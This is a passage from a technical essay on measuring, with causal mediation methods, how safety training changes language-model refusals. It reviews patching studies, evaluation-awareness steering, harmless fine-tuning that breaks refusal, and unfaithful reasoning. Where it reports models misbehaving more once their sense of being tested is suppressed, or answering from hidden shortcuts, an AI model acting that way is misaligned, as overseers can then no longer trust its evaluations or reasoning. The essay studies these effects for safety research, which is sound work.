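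### Interaction between a component and the rest of the model

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of a patch determines which effect it measures. "Noising" inserts an activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, which gives the NIE. "Denoising" inserts the original activation into a run on the altered prompt, which gives the PIE. The two results therefore differ by the mediated interaction.

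They measured both effects for every attention head in several models and compared the resulting rankings. When the only change to the prompt was from a singular word to its plural, the rank correlation was 0.996, so the choice of effect made almost no difference to the ranking. The correlation was 0.603 for a test of gender bias and about 0.51 for two tasks with larger changes to the prompt. On those two tasks it fell in larger models, to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

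One head in GPT-2 small shows how much the estimated effect can depend on the direction of the experiment. The model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the outcome is its preference for the right name, measured in logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its word probabilities). The head has a PIE of 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, but an interaction of −2.281, which leaves an NIE of only 0.294. The head raises the preference a lot when the other heads have no useful information, but removing it from the intact model lowers the preference only a little.

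Interactions between heads can be just as large. Patching all 144 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads that researchers had identified as the mechanism for the task lowered it by 4.75. The other heads help slightly when those 26 are working but push towards the wrong name when the 26 are patched, so adding up the effects of single components can be badly misleading.

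Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, and δ_B how far it moves everything that reaches the later layers by other routes. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the function from the later layers' input to the outcome. The size of the interaction is at most the length of δ_M, times the length of δ_B, times the greatest curvature. Similar prompts keep both distances short. If the later layers respond in a straight line, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction, however different the prompts are.

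### When the treatment is a change of weights

The result assumes that the later layers stay the same. They do when only the prompt changes, but safety training can change them too.

Write m₀ and m₁ for the component's output before and after training, b₀ and b₁ for what arrives by other routes, and Ψ₀ and Ψ₁ for the later layers of the two checkpoints. The interaction is then

[Ψ₁(m₁ + b₁) − Ψ₁(m₀ + b₁)] − [Ψ₀(m₁ + b₀) − Ψ₀(m₀ + b₀)].

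The first bracket is the NIE and the second is the PIE. Adding and subtracting the old layers' response to the same change in m at b₁ splits the interaction in two:

- **Changed use of the component:** [Ψ₁(m₁ + b₁) − Ψ₁(m₀ + b₁)] − [Ψ₀(m₁ + b₁) − Ψ₀(m₀ + b₁)]
- **Curvature of the old layers:** δ_Mᵀ H̄₀ δ_B

Linear responses no longer make the interaction zero. If each checkpoint's later layers multiply their input by fixed weights w₀ or w₁, the curvature term is zero but the other term is (w₁ − w₀)·δ_M. The whole 15-point interaction in the refusal example comes from this other term.

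Using the same prompt for both checkpoints doesn't keep the interaction small either, because their weights can differ greatly. A smaller training change does help, because halving both the rise in recognition and the change in its effect would cut the interaction to a quarter but the PIE only to a half. The NIE and PIE should therefore be closer for neighbouring checkpoints than for the first and last of a long training run.

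Zhou's experiments measure the first of the two terms almost in isolation. They replace the complete state entering a late layer at every token position. This leaves no other route to the later layers, so δ_B is zero. The outcome is how strongly the model prefers the instruction-tuned version's next token to the base model's at the first point where the two disagree.

Swapping in the instruction-tuned late layers raised this preference by an average of 0.759 logits across the five pairs of models when those layers received the base model's state, and by 2.439 when they received the instruction-tuned model's state. The first figure is the NDE, and the difference, 1.680, is the mediated interaction, which was positive in all five pairs. Most of the effect of the instruction-tuned late layers therefore depends on the early layers also being instruction-tuned.

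This is not true of all training. Among seven descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, the interaction ranged from −0.54 to +2.20 logits. It was lowest in OpenMath2, a version trained on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, OpenMath2's late layers added 3.43 logits when run on the base model's state and 3.28 when run on its own, so they worked just as well without the rest of the training.

The descendants differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled comparison. Two sets of models learned to give identical answers in four formats, one set from plain instructions and the other from made-up codes. Learning the codes increased the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the NIE and PIE can therefore vary between training sets that teach the same behaviour.

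Patching studies often measure a model's preference between answers because this takes only a single pass through the model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swapped single layers between base and preference-tuned models and measured the gap in log-probability between a good and a bad answer. A shift in this preference may not change behaviour. In Zhou's data, swapping the late layers changed the model's top choice of token about half the time, but even a changed token is weak evidence of whether the complete answer would be a refusal.

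### Patches across fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on just 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from zero to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and to 68% for Qwen2.5 7B.

They then patched activations between the model before the harmless training (the safe version) and after it (the damaged version). They measured the refusal margin, the gap between the strongest refusal word and the strongest compliance word at the start of the answer. Putting the safe version's final-layer activation into the damaged version restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse patch made the safe version's margin negative. If A is the harmless training, the first result is the share mediated with training held on, and the second concerns the indirect effect with training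 held off.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change, but the patch doesn't establish this. After the final layer, only a normalisation step and the conversion into word scores remain, so the activation there almost completely determines the first word. Replacing it would restore nearly the whole margin even if the training had changed only the first layer. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that patching activations shows where information takes effect as the model runs, which isn't necessarily where training changed the weights.

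The evidence that the damaged model still recognises harm is better. Training on 10 safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut them from 60% to 2% in one version of Llama, but only from 86% to 35% in another.

By the same reasoning, a complete final-layer patch should almost reproduce the other run's output, which provides a check on any patching code. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) inserted activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones, and found that replacing the final layer moved the output away from the harmless result in all six models. They interpret this as blinding the model to danger. But a complete replacement should have given the harmless result, so the patch may have missed part of the state or misaligned the two prompts. As another check,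 Zhou patched a model with its own activations and recovered its original output exactly.

Loos and Eberle's evidence about behaviour is more informative because their patched models wrote complete answers. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. In one task, training on bad medical advice raised Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned answers to test questions from 0% to 7.2%. The base model's rate was 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. The PIE through the cache is therefore 4.8 percentage points, two thirds of the total effect.

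Habits such as always answering in German usually transferred with the cache too, and mostly disappeared from the fine-tuned model when it used the base model's cache. Skills such as extracting structured data mostly did not transfer. In Qwen, bad behaviour could depend heavily on a single token. Supplying the fine-tuned model's cache for every prompt token except the last did not make the base model misaligned, but the fine-tuned model was misaligned only when it used its own cache. This is a positive interaction, because the behaviour required both the changed cache and the changed weights.

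The position of the patch matters as well as the layer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave models true and false statements, some of them negated, and asked whether each was true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models answered badly until they were trained further. From the middle layers onwards, patching between checkpoints transferred this improvement only at positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own representation also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. A probe can therefore read a concept accurately at a position where changing the activation would not affect the answer.

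### Suppressing the representation of being tested

AI companies have used a related method to study evaluation awareness. They push the model's activations away from a direction associated with being tested, rather than copying a state from another checkpoint, and then measure the model's behaviour again.

Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on LessWrong. Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of third-party notes on that model's system card, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

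The notes also describe a comparison of six steering conditions in which awareness and misaligned behaviour tended to rise together. If awareness only restrained the model, we would expect misaligned behaviour to fall as awareness rose. Either awareness has several effects, or the steering also changed behaviour through something other than awareness.

Results for open models don't agree on the direction either. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. Steering in random directions had no such effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. But this control does little to rule out that the steering direction overlaps with refusal, the problem Feng and colleagues found in QwQ-32B.

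None of these results is an NIE for safety training, because each comes from lowering or raising awareness in a single trained model. The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that awareness was hiding some misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much of an improvement over an earlier checkpoint ran through awareness. To measure that, a developer would have to set awareness to the earlier checkpoint's level on each prompt, and that level may not be zero. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that steering could make OLMo 3 mention tests more at every stage of its training, including the base model, so at least part of the link from internal awareness to written mentions existed before any safety training.

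### Answering from another model's reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to transfer between checkpoints than an activation, because both checkpoints read the same language. The untrained model reasons about a prompt, and the trained model then answers from the prompt and that reasoning. Only the text is transferred, since the trained model computes its own activations as it reads. Averaging the trained model's refusals gives E[Y(1, M(0))], where M is the full reasoning text.

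When M is the full text, confounding between M and Y disappears even without a transplant. A model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends only on the weights, the prompt and the tokens so far. For checkpoint a and prompt p, we can write

- reasoning: M = g_a(p, U)
- answer: Y = h_a(p, M, V)

where U and V are the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. These are independent. Once we fix the prompt and the checkpoint, M varies only because of U, while Y(a′, m) = h_a′(p, m, V) varies only because of V. So

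Y(a′, m) ⊥ M | A = a, X = p,

which is the ignorability condition that was so hard to defend for a probe reading.

Any hidden intention that could shape both the reasoning and the answer is a state the model computes from the prompt and the words so far. It is the same in every run on a prompt if it comes from the prompt alone, and if it also depends on the words, the text already contains what produced it.

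The argument fails if part of the text is missing, for example when a company shows outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. For an agent, M must also include the results of any tools the agent used while reasoning.

### When a score replaces the text

Reducing the text to a score brings confounding back. Suppose the trained model writes "this could hurt someone" in half of its runs on a prompt. It refuses in 90% of the runs with that sentence and 10% of the runs without it. It also mentions a test in 80% of the runs with the sentence and 20% of those without it, but the mention has no effect on whether it refuses. Before training, the sentence was just as common, and the model mentioned a test in a random 10% of runs.

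Transplanting the old reasoning leaves refusals at 50%, so the NIE is zero. An analyst who records only the mentions would get a different answer. The trained model refuses in 74% of runs with a mention and 26% of runs without one, so the mediation formula gives a refusal rate of 0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.26 = 31%, and an NIE of 19 points. The estimates differ because the analyst left out the sentence about harm, which made it a hidden confounder even though it was in the text.

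An analyst could keep the full text and avoid the transplant by reweighting existing runs. The doubly robust estimator requires the probability of M under each checkpoint. When M is written reasoning, the analyst can compute this without fitting a model, by running each checkpoint over the text and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token.

These weights are exact but nearly useless for texts of ordinary length. Suppose the log of the ratio between the two checkpoints' probabilities averages 0.05 per token, a difference of about 5%. Over 200 tokens the logs add up to 10, so the ratio for the whole text is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Over 2,000 tokens it is about 10⁴³. A typical run from the trained model then gets almost no weight, and the estimate depends on extremely rare runs that read like the old model's. Transplanting avoids this problem because the old model writes the reasoning,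 but it requires sampling new answers.

A transplant does have the other weakness of patches, since the trained model may never write such reasoning itself. The result can also be uninformative if the reasoning ends with "so I should refuse", because the trained model may just carry out that decision, and nearly all of the effect will then appear to run through the text. To learn about one part of the reasoning, such as a mention of a test, a developer has to edit that part and let the model continue from there.

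### Whether answers follow the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran a transplant of this kind, but their treatment was a hint in the prompt and the model stayed the same. They added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and looked at reasoning that did not mention it. They then measured the probability of the hinted answer in three conditions:

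| Hint in the prompt | Reasoning written | Use |
|---|---|---|
| No | without the hint | baseline |
| Yes | without the hint | minus the baseline, gives the direct effect |
| No | with the hint | minus the baseline, gives the indirect effect |

Their indirect effect is measured with the hint absent, so it is the PIE in the terms used here. For the professor hint, it was clearly different from zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when the hint gave the answer in the question's metadata, but usually smaller when black squares marked the correct answers in the examples. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

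So a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. This is less surprising if the reasoning argues for the hinted answer or states it. The judge model detected only 31% of the mentions that human annotators had marked, so some of the reasoning it classed as not mentioning the hint may have done so.

Agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer is much weaker evidence of mediation than an answer that changes to match edited reasoning. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a checklist, query or calculation that fully determined the right answer, then edited it and asked for the answer again. On three of the four tasks, the answer matched the model's working before the edit 18 to 23 percentage points more often, on average, than it matched both before and after.

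The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap. When it traced the steps of a short program, its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. It could probably work out the answer from the program. Ignoring a false step is sensible if the aim is to be right, but for mediation it means that the trace mostly did not produce the answer. When an external tool calculated the answer from the working, the gap largely disappeared.

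Training can also change how much a model relies on its reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, altered reinforcement learning to make it harder for the model to learn shortcuts from the prompt straight to the answer. One version stopped the answer from attending to the prompt during each update. On arithmetic with hints and on code repair, the models' answers came to depend more on the written reasoning, and their shortcuts became easier to see in that reasoning.

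If safety training has a similar effect, the old and new models will respond differently to the same transplanted text. Giving the old model the new model's reasoning measures only the pure indirect effect (PIE), so a developer should also give the new model the old model's reasoning.

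## How much hidden confounding a result can survive

A developer who has only transcripts and scores cannot set M directly and has to estimate the indirect effect statistically. The estimate's weakest assumption is that nothing hidden affects both M and Y, which no amount of test data can confirm.

In each of two hypothetical worlds, training raises M by 2 and Y by 1. All the noise is normally distributed, and R is an unrecorded prompt feature.

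- In the first world, M = 2A + R + noise and Y = A + R + noise, where R and both noise terms have variance 1. M has no effect on Y.
- In the second world, M = 2A + noise with variance 2, and Y = 0.5M + noise with variance 1.5. The whole effect runs through M.

In both worlds, M and Y each have variance 2 within a checkpoint, and their covariance is 1. Averages, variances and covariance fully determine a joint normal distribution, so the two results tables look the same at any sample size. But the NIE is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

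*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) proves a general version of this. In a linear model with a randomised treatment, the data alone put no limit on the indirect effect in either direction. The paper proposes a sensitivity analysis that shows how strong hidden confounding would have to be to change the conclusion.

### The correlation method

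The method uses the Baron–Kenny equations for M and Y, whose errors contain everything the equations leave out. If a hidden prompt feature affects both M and Y, it is part of both errors and makes them correlate. Call this correlation ρ. The analyst can't estimate it from the fitted residuals, because least squares makes those uncorrelated whatever the truth is. Instead, the analyst assumes a value for ρ and recalculates:

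indirect effect = (a·σ_Y/σ_M) × [r − ρ × √((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))].

Here a is the effect of training on M, r is the correlation between M and Y within a checkpoint, and σ_Y and σ_M are their standard deviations within a checkpoint. In the two worlds above, a = 2, the standard deviations are equal and r = 1/2, which gives:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
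| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.96 | 1.96 |

The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals r, because the assumed confounding then accounts for the entire association between M and Y. In the first world, the true value of ρ is 0.5, because both errors consist of R plus noise and so have variance 2 and covariance 1.

A correlation between errors is hard to picture, so Imai and colleagues also express it through the strength of a single hidden confounder. ρ² is the share of M's error variance that the confounder explains, multiplied by the share of Y's error variance that it explains. In the first world, R explains half of each, so ρ² = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5.

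They applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version made students less tolerant of the Klan, and the estimated effect through their concern for public order was −0.51 points. That estimate would fall to zero at ρ = −0.68. A confounder could produce this correlation by explaining, for example, 68% of the error variance in both concern for public order and tolerance.

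The sign of ρ also matters. The researchers worried that political ideology was a confounder, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are sometimes more sympathetic to the Klan. Such confounding would make ρ positive, so the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

Imai, Keele and Tingley, in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, report a much more fragile result. Workshops for unemployed people slightly reduced symptoms of depression, apparently in part by making participants more confident about finding work. The estimate of this indirect effect, calculated as if everyone received the training, is zero at ρ = −0.165, and its confidence interval already includes zero at ρ = −0.06. They say there is no absolute threshold for an acceptable ρ, so an analyst has to judge whether a confounder of the required strength is plausible.

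The method covers only confounders that precede the treatment. For safety training, these are features of the prompts. It doesn't cover general caution or anything else that training changes.

### A randomised trial of an AI tutor

A recent study of an AI system shows how easily readers can take too much reassurance from such an analysis. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, where all students had the same chatbot tutor. For a random half, an algorithm chose each practice problem to suit the student, while the others worked through a fixed sequence. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the algorithm raised scores on a written exam by about 0.15 standard deviations.

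The researchers then estimated how much of this gain ran through engagement, which they measured in two ways:

| | Time on the platform | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Indirect effect | 0.193 | 0.153 |
| Direct effect | −0.031 | 0.009 |
| Share mediated | 119% | 94% |
| ρ at which the indirect effect vanishes | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

The effects are in standard deviations of the exam score. The main text gives slightly different indirect effects, 0.185 and 0.149. Chung and colleagues plot the indirect effect against ρ. It falls as ρ rises and crosses zero at about ρ = 0.3, which they describe as robustness to moderate confounding. They also say the estimates are not necessarily causal, because nobody assigned engagement at random.

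However, their claim that engagement accounts for almost all of the gain fails well before ρ reaches 0.3. By the formula above, the indirect effect through time falls to about 0.13 at ρ = 0.1 (a mediated share of 81%) and 0.07 at ρ = 0.2 (42%).

Diligence could plausibly be a confounder of this strength, because diligent students spend longer on the platform and probably also study more elsewhere. If diligence explained half of the error variance in time on the platform, it would need to explain only 8% of the error variance in exam scores for ρ to reach 0.2, and 18% for ρ to reach 0.3. The analysis adjusted for school performance and reasons for enrolling, which only partly capture diligence.

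Problem difficulty is a possible confounder that ρ does not cover. The algorithm gave students somewhat harder problems, which may take longer and also teach more. The researchers checked this with a pilot study that assigned difficulty at random. Harder problems had no significant average effect on exam scores, but the regression had only 28 students and its estimate was very imprecise (0.42 standard deviations per level of difficulty, with a standard error of 0.36).

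### Sensitivity analysis for the doubly robust estimator

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser describe the hidden confounding by its result, without assuming anything about its source. Their method therefore covers confounders that training creates, and it doesn't require linear models. The analyst specifies a selection-bias function:

t(a, m, x) = E[Y(1, m) | A=a, M=m, X=x] − E[Y(1, m) | A=a, M≠m, X=x].

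This compares prompts whose reading at checkpoint a is m with prompts of the same kind that have a different reading. If the trained model's reading were set to m on all of them, how much more often would it refuse the first group? Without hidden confounding, t is zero everywhere. For any other choice of t, the analyst replaces the trained model's refusal rate μ(m, x) in the mediation formula with

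μ(m, x) − t(1, m, x) × [1 − f(m | 1, x)] + t(0, m, x) × [1 − f(m | 0, x)].

In the refusal example, the main worry was that the trained model might refuse many of the prompts it recognises as harmful even if it didn't recognise them. Suppose it recognised no prompts as harmful, and let λ be its refusal rate on the prompts it actually recognises minus its refusal rate on those it actually misses. Then t(1, 0) = −λ, and we can leave the other values of t at zero. The refusal rate for M=0 rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.8λ, so the cross-world mean is 0.48 + 0.56λ and the NIE is 0.30 − 0.56λ.

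| λ | NIE | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 61% |
| 0.1 | 24 points | 50% |
| 0.3 | 13 points | 27% |
| 0.54 | 0 points | 0% |

For the NIE to be zero, the trained model would have to refuse 84% of the prompts it now recognises even if it didn't recognise them. It refuses 90% of them now, so recognition would make little difference to whether it refuses. A developer might reasonably rule that out and conclude that some of the effect runs through recognition, but even a small λ changes the 61% figure substantially.

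With real data, the analyst repeats the doubly robust estimate for each choice of t and reports the range of results with their confidence intervals. This version requires a correct mediator model and either a correct outcome model or a correct treatment model. When both checkpoints answer every prompt, the treatment model is known, so only the mediator model has to be correct. M must also have a finite number of values, so the method suits a yes/no reading better than a continuous score.

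The hardest part is choosing t, because it can differ for every reading, checkpoint and kind of prompt. Reporting a few simple patterns for t, as in the table, at least makes the choice easy for readers to challenge.

### Testing for full mediation

The joint test by Huber and colleagues covers both full mediation and an unconfounded M by checking whether the two checkpoints refuse equally often when the reading and the kind of prompt are the same.

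In the refusal example, the trained model refuses 90% of recognised prompts and the untrained model refuses 50%, so a test on a few hundred prompts would reject full mediation, the hypothesis that training affects refusal only through M. That result would tell the developer little, because safety training usually does more than change M. The test is most useful when a developer believes full mediation holds, for example when M is the complete text of the model's reasoning.

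Huber and colleagues contrast their test with an earlier one by Soonwoo Kwon and Jonathan Roth, which tests only for full mediation and allows hidden confounding of M and Y. A rejection by the earlier test therefore points to a direct effect, but the test requires that M be discrete and that the treatment move it in only one direction. A developer who runs both checkpoints on the same prompts can check the second requirement by looking for prompts that lost their positive reading.

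The joint test can also pass when both parts of the hypothesis are false. In the first of the two linear worlds, M has no effect on Y and R confounds the two, but the direct effect and the confounding cancel exactly, so the treatment no longer predicts Y given M. The researchers exclude exact cancellation by assumption, but approximate cancellation could still let the test pass in a sample of ordinary size.

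### The front-door criterion

Pearl's front-door criterion allows a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome if the whole effect runs through M. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, generalise it to allow a direct effect as well. They estimate how average behaviour would change if M took its untreated value while everyone kept their actual treatment. In a refusal table with the same number of rows from each checkpoint, this effect is 15 points, half the NIE, because only the trained rows change.

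The criterion drops the assumption that A and Y have no common cause, which developers can already satisfy by running both checkpoints on the same prompts. It still requires M and Y to be unconfounded, which is harder for developers to satisfy.

The approach is a poor fit for deployment logs, where users choose the model and people with riskier requests may prefer one version. It requires that the hidden cause not affect M, and risky requests almost certainly affect a harm reading. The approach fits better when a known rule sets M, as with the savings advice that Fulcher and colleagues studied, which health workers gave to pregnant women in Zanzibar. A comparable M for a chatbot would be a warning that the developer's software inserts according to recorded criteria.

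### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares changes in Y instead of levels, so a hidden cause drops out if it adds the same amount to Y before and after treatment. *Difference-in-Differences with a Mediator* (Deng, Wei and Ouyang, 2026) extends this idea to mediation. In one of its models, a hidden variable affects both M and Y. This would normally bias the estimate of the indirect effect, but the variable's contribution to Y is constant over time and cancels.

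A developer using this design would need three checkpoints: a common starting point, one trained further with safety data, and one trained further without it. The analyst subtracts each prompt's refusal rate at the starting point from its later refusal rate. If bluntness adds 40 percentage points to the refusal rate both at the starting point and in the version trained without safety data, the subtraction cancels that effect, even if bluntness has a different effect in the safety-trained version.

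This identifies the PIE, which Deng and colleagues call the natural indirect effect. Identifying the NIE in the same way would require bluntness to add as much to refusals after safety training as before. That assumption may not hold, because the purpose of the training may be to change how the model responds to blunt requests.

Other requirements are also awkward for checkpoints. The method doesn't allow for confounders that the training itself induces. If the starting model's harm reading already influenced its refusals, the analyst has to include that reading in X. Positivity then requires the version trained without safety data to show the same changes in readings on some similar prompts, which is unlikely if its extra training barely changed its readings.

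Economists usually support such designs by checking that the two groups moved in parallel before treatment. When both versions share a starting point and answer the same prompts, they pass this check by design, so passing it provides no evidence about confounding between M and Y.

Huber and Oberhänsli (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences for Mediation Analysis Using Double Machine Learning*, instead compare groups defined by both treatment and observed M. Their method allows different prompts in each period and doesn't require a reading from the starting checkpoint, so a developer could use old test results. But it assumes that refusal rates for prompts that now have different readings would have changed equally if the model and reading had been the same. Deng and colleagues object that grouping by an observed M can itself create differences in trend, because training and hidden causes both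 affect which group a prompt ends up in.

### Placebo measures

Developers can also run the analysis on a measure known not to carry the effect. Any indirect effect estimated for that measure, beyond sampling error, is bias.

Training has to change a measure for it to be a good placebo. In the tutor trial, the number of completed problems was almost identical in both groups (p = 0.905). This is evidence against the idea that students learned more by solving more problems, but it doesn't test the mediation method. Because the treatment didn't change the measure, the estimated indirect effect would be close to zero however badly the measure was confounded.

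For safety training, a better placebo would be a probe reading that training shifts and that depends on similar features of the prompts, but that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to refuse. The developer would have to confirm that the model doesn't use it by changing the corresponding activations. If harm recognition has an estimated NIE of 30 points and the placebo has 20, the developer has little reason to trust the 30-point estimate. Subtracting 20 from it isn't a reliable correction, because a hidden feature may affect the two readings by different amounts.

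A simpler way to check the link between M and Y is to use a harm reading from an unrelated model. That reading can't influence the trained model's answers, so it shouldn't help predict refusals once the analyst knows M and X. If it does, either X omits a relevant feature of the prompts or M doesn't fully capture recognition.

### A training change that bypasses M

The same logic applies to the treatment. If a training change is known to affect refusals without using M, its estimated NIE should be zero. Training only the layers after the point where the probe reads the prompt is the obvious way to make such a change, but it leaves every reading unchanged, so the mediation formula gives zero whether or not there is confounding.

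A more demanding control lets training change the reading but prevents the reading from affecting the answer. At each checkpoint, the developer records the reading, then holds the corresponding part of the activations at one fixed value while the model completes its answer. The recorded readings still differ between checkpoints and depend on the prompts and on changes caused by training, such as caution. If the intervention removes every route from the reading to the answer, the true NIE is zero. In the earlier example with blunt and veiled prompts, where the reading had no effect, an analyst who left bluntness out of X would estimate an NIE of 20 points and know that X was inadequate.

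A developer who can do this could also measure the NIE directly on the same model. The control is useful for choosing X before analysing other checkpoints where only readings and answers are available. A clean result carries over to those checkpoints only if the same things confound M and Y in them.

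## Two published mediation analyses of AI safety outcomes

Two published studies estimate how much of a change in AI safety ran through a measured intermediate step. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on six data sets and asked why some of the resulting models were easier to attack. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues asked why teams of AI agents build less safe software than a single agent. The fine-tuning mostly weakened the model's safeguards, and Srinivasan and colleagues changed how agents worked together without changing their weights, so neither treatment is safety training.

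| | Fine-tuning study | Agent-team study |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment (A) | A feature of the fine-tuning data, such as toxicity | How the agents are organised |
| Unit | A data set | A run |
| Intermediate measure (M) | How fast activations change during fine-tuning | Whether any agent tests the system, discovers harm and tries to fix it |
| Outcome (Y) | Share of attacks that succeed | Share of sepsis cases that the software catches |
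| Estimator | Apparently a linear regression on averages | Shrinkage of a regression coefficient |

### Toxic data, drift and attack success

Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, separately on four ordinary data sets (general instructions, engineering, law and cybersecurity) and two harmful ones. They measured how often automated attacks got each model to fulfil harmful requests. Averaged over three attacks, the rate was 18.8% before fine-tuning, 20–22% after training on any of the ordinary data sets, and 42.5% and 61.7% after training on the harmful ones.

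Their intermediate measure was representation drift. Every 50 training steps, they compared the model's activations with those from 50 steps earlier and took one minus the cosine similarity, so zero means that the activations still point the same way. At the same checkpoints they measured attack success with a further kind of attack. They reported these effects:

| Feature of the data | Indirect | Direct | Total | Share mediated |
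|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 93% |
| Prompt length | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.72 | 84% |
| Prompt sentiment | −0.59 | −0.01 | −0.60 | 99% |
| Prompt word variety | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 105% |
| Response toxicity | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 10% |
| Response word variety | −0.89 | 0.12 | −0.77 | 115% |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that toxic prompts make the model more vulnerable by increasing drift, and that the results as a whole support a causal link from data features to vulnerability through drift.

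Their definition of the direct effect doesn't match that use. They write it as

E[Y | do(T=t, M=m)] − E[Y | do(T=t′, M=m)],

where T is the feature and "do" means setting a variable by intervention. Both terms fix drift at the same value m, so this is a controlled direct effect in the terminology of Huber and colleagues. Pandey and colleagues then add the direct and indirect effects to get the total. With a controlled effect, the sum is right only if the feature has the same direct effect at every level of drift. In the refusal example, the same sum would give 40 or 70 points, depending on m, when the total effect is 49. A linear regression without an interaction term hides the problem, because it assumes that all these direct effects are equal.

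A feature such as toxicity also has many possible levels, so an effect must compare two of them. *Double Debiased Machine Learning for Mediation Analysis with Continuous Treatments* (2025) defines every direct and indirect effect for a specified pair of levels, t and t′. The table doesn't specify a pair for its effects, though the published data suggest what the effects mean.

### Six observations

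The analysis uses one average per data set for each feature, so the features vary only between data sets. Drift and attack success also vary between checkpoints, but Pandey and colleagues seem to have averaged these as well. We can reproduce the reported figures by averaging drift and attack success over each data set's ten checkpoints, expressing all three variables in standard deviations, and fitting an ordinary linear regression to the resulting six rows. This gives an indirect effect of 0.82 and a direct effect of 0.06 for prompt toxicity, and 0.10 and 0.84 respectively for response toxicity.

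Each analysis therefore appears to fit three coefficients to six observations. The effects are also smaller than they look. The six average attack success rates range from 61% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so a total effect of 0.88 amounts to about 3 percentage points.

The reported p-values are similarly misleading. The value for the indirect effect of prompt toxicity, 0.0053, matches a test of whether toxicity predicts drift. An indirect effect also requires drift to predict attack success after controlling for toxicity, and the p-value for that link is about 0.25 on the same six rows. None of the six features passes both tests at the 5% level. Response toxicity and drift have a correlation of 0.99 across the data sets, so no regression could separate their effects.

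A related problem affects an earlier step of the study, in which Pandey and colleagues screened features by their rank correlation with attack success. For response length, they report a correlation of 0.714 with p = 0.00087. That p-value fits 18 observations, whereas the same correlation in six observations would give about 0.11. Judging from these figures, they most likely counted three attacks on each of six models as 18 separate cases, which would be false replication.

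More rows of the same kind would not help much, because the two harmful data sets differ from the other four in almost every way. They lie at one end of the range on five of the six features in the table, so those five rows largely describe a single contrast between harmful and ordinary data. A simple explanation for that contrast is that training on harmful answers teaches a model to give them. Such training could also change the activations quickly, and then drift and attack success would rise together without one causing the other.

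Drift is also a questionable measure of how far a model has moved, because it records the speed of change and so falls towards zero as training settles. With one of the harmful data sets, drift fell from 0.0116 at step 100 to 0.0001 at step 500, while attack success stayed near 70%. Across all 60 checkpoints, the correlation between drift and attack success is zero once we subtract each data set's averages.

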